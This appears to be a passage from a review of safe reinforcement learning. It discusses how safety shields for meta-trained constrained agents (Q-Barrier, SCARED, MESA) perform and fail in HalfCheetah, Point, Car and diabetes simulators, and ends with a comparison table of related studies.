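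In HalfCheetah, the shield cut the cost by 81% and the return by 39%. Budgets averaged 2.5, so the shielded agent left most of its budget unused. Some of the lost return may be unavoidable at the tightest budgets, but the shield's errors probably explain much of it. This environment had by far the largest error in predicting the next vector. In about 20% of decisions where the agent had budget left, none of the sampled actions passed the check, and sampling 16 actions instead of 8 made almost no difference. The hard version had a higher return but higher costs. Kwon and colleagues suggest that small errors can flip an action between "safe" and "unsafe" when the filter uses a strict threshold.

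Average cost exceeded the budget only at budgets near zero. However, the published results do not include violation rates for individual episodes, so they do not show how often the shield prevented an episode from exceeding its budget.

### When the filter fails with the policy

A filter is most useful when it makes different mistakes from the policy it checks. Q-Barrier's critics learned from the same training tasks as SCARED and use the same encoder, so they may share its mistakes. In the centre-to-edge rooms, for example, obstacles were rare near the edges during training, so the policy may favour routes along the edge and the critics may underestimate the cost of those routes. Taking the highest of four estimates doesn't help if all four are too low. Once the robot has hit something, the history contains evidence that can correct both the policy and the critics. This explanation would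 fit the results in Point and Car, where the shield helped only after the first episodes, but the experiments do not isolate the cause.

Long deployments provide more direct evidence. Kwon and colleagues trained SCARED and its shield on histories of about 20 episodes in Point and Car, then ran them for 100. In Point, the return fell from 0.64 in episode 20 to 0.34 in episode 100, while the cost rose from 1.7 to 11.5 with the shield running throughout. In Car, the return fell from 0.91 in episode 20 to 0.04 in episode 50. The rooms had not changed and the history window was no longer than in training, but the deployment was longer than any in training. The results do not show whether the cost rose in Point because the critics' estimates were wrong or because the policy offered no safer actions.

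Other methods share this weakness to different degrees. In MESA, by Luo and colleagues, the same risk estimate triggers and trains the recovery policy, so an underestimate can affect both the trigger and the policy. The diabetes and function-encoder shields refit their forecasts to recent data but can only combine patterns learned in training. CASRL's second check, which uses an engineering model, is more independent.

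No published study appears to test a novelty detector, a fallback policy and a constrained meta-trained agent together. The closest studies each lack at least one of these:

| Work | Signal of unfamiliarity | Separate fallback policy | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seo and colleagues | calibrated ensemble disagreement | yes | not meta-trained |
| Wendl and colleagues | ensemble disagreement, added to predicted cost | yes | constrained, not meta-trained |
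| Zhang and colleagues | ensemble disagreement about catastrophes | no | trained on many tasks, no cost budget |
| Luo and colleagues | none separate from the risk estimate | yes | constrained and meta-trained |
| Kwon and colleagues, Q-Barrier | none separate from the cost estimate | no | constrained and meta-trained |

The dark room would be an easy place to combine them, but it would test the fallback only weakly because standing still is always safe there. The diabetes simulator would be a harder test. The experiment suggested earlier, which meta-trains on adults and tests on a child, could use a pump's fixed safety rules as the fallback. Running those rules from the first step would show whether they are safe for the child. Running them only after a detector triggers would show how much harm the delay adds.
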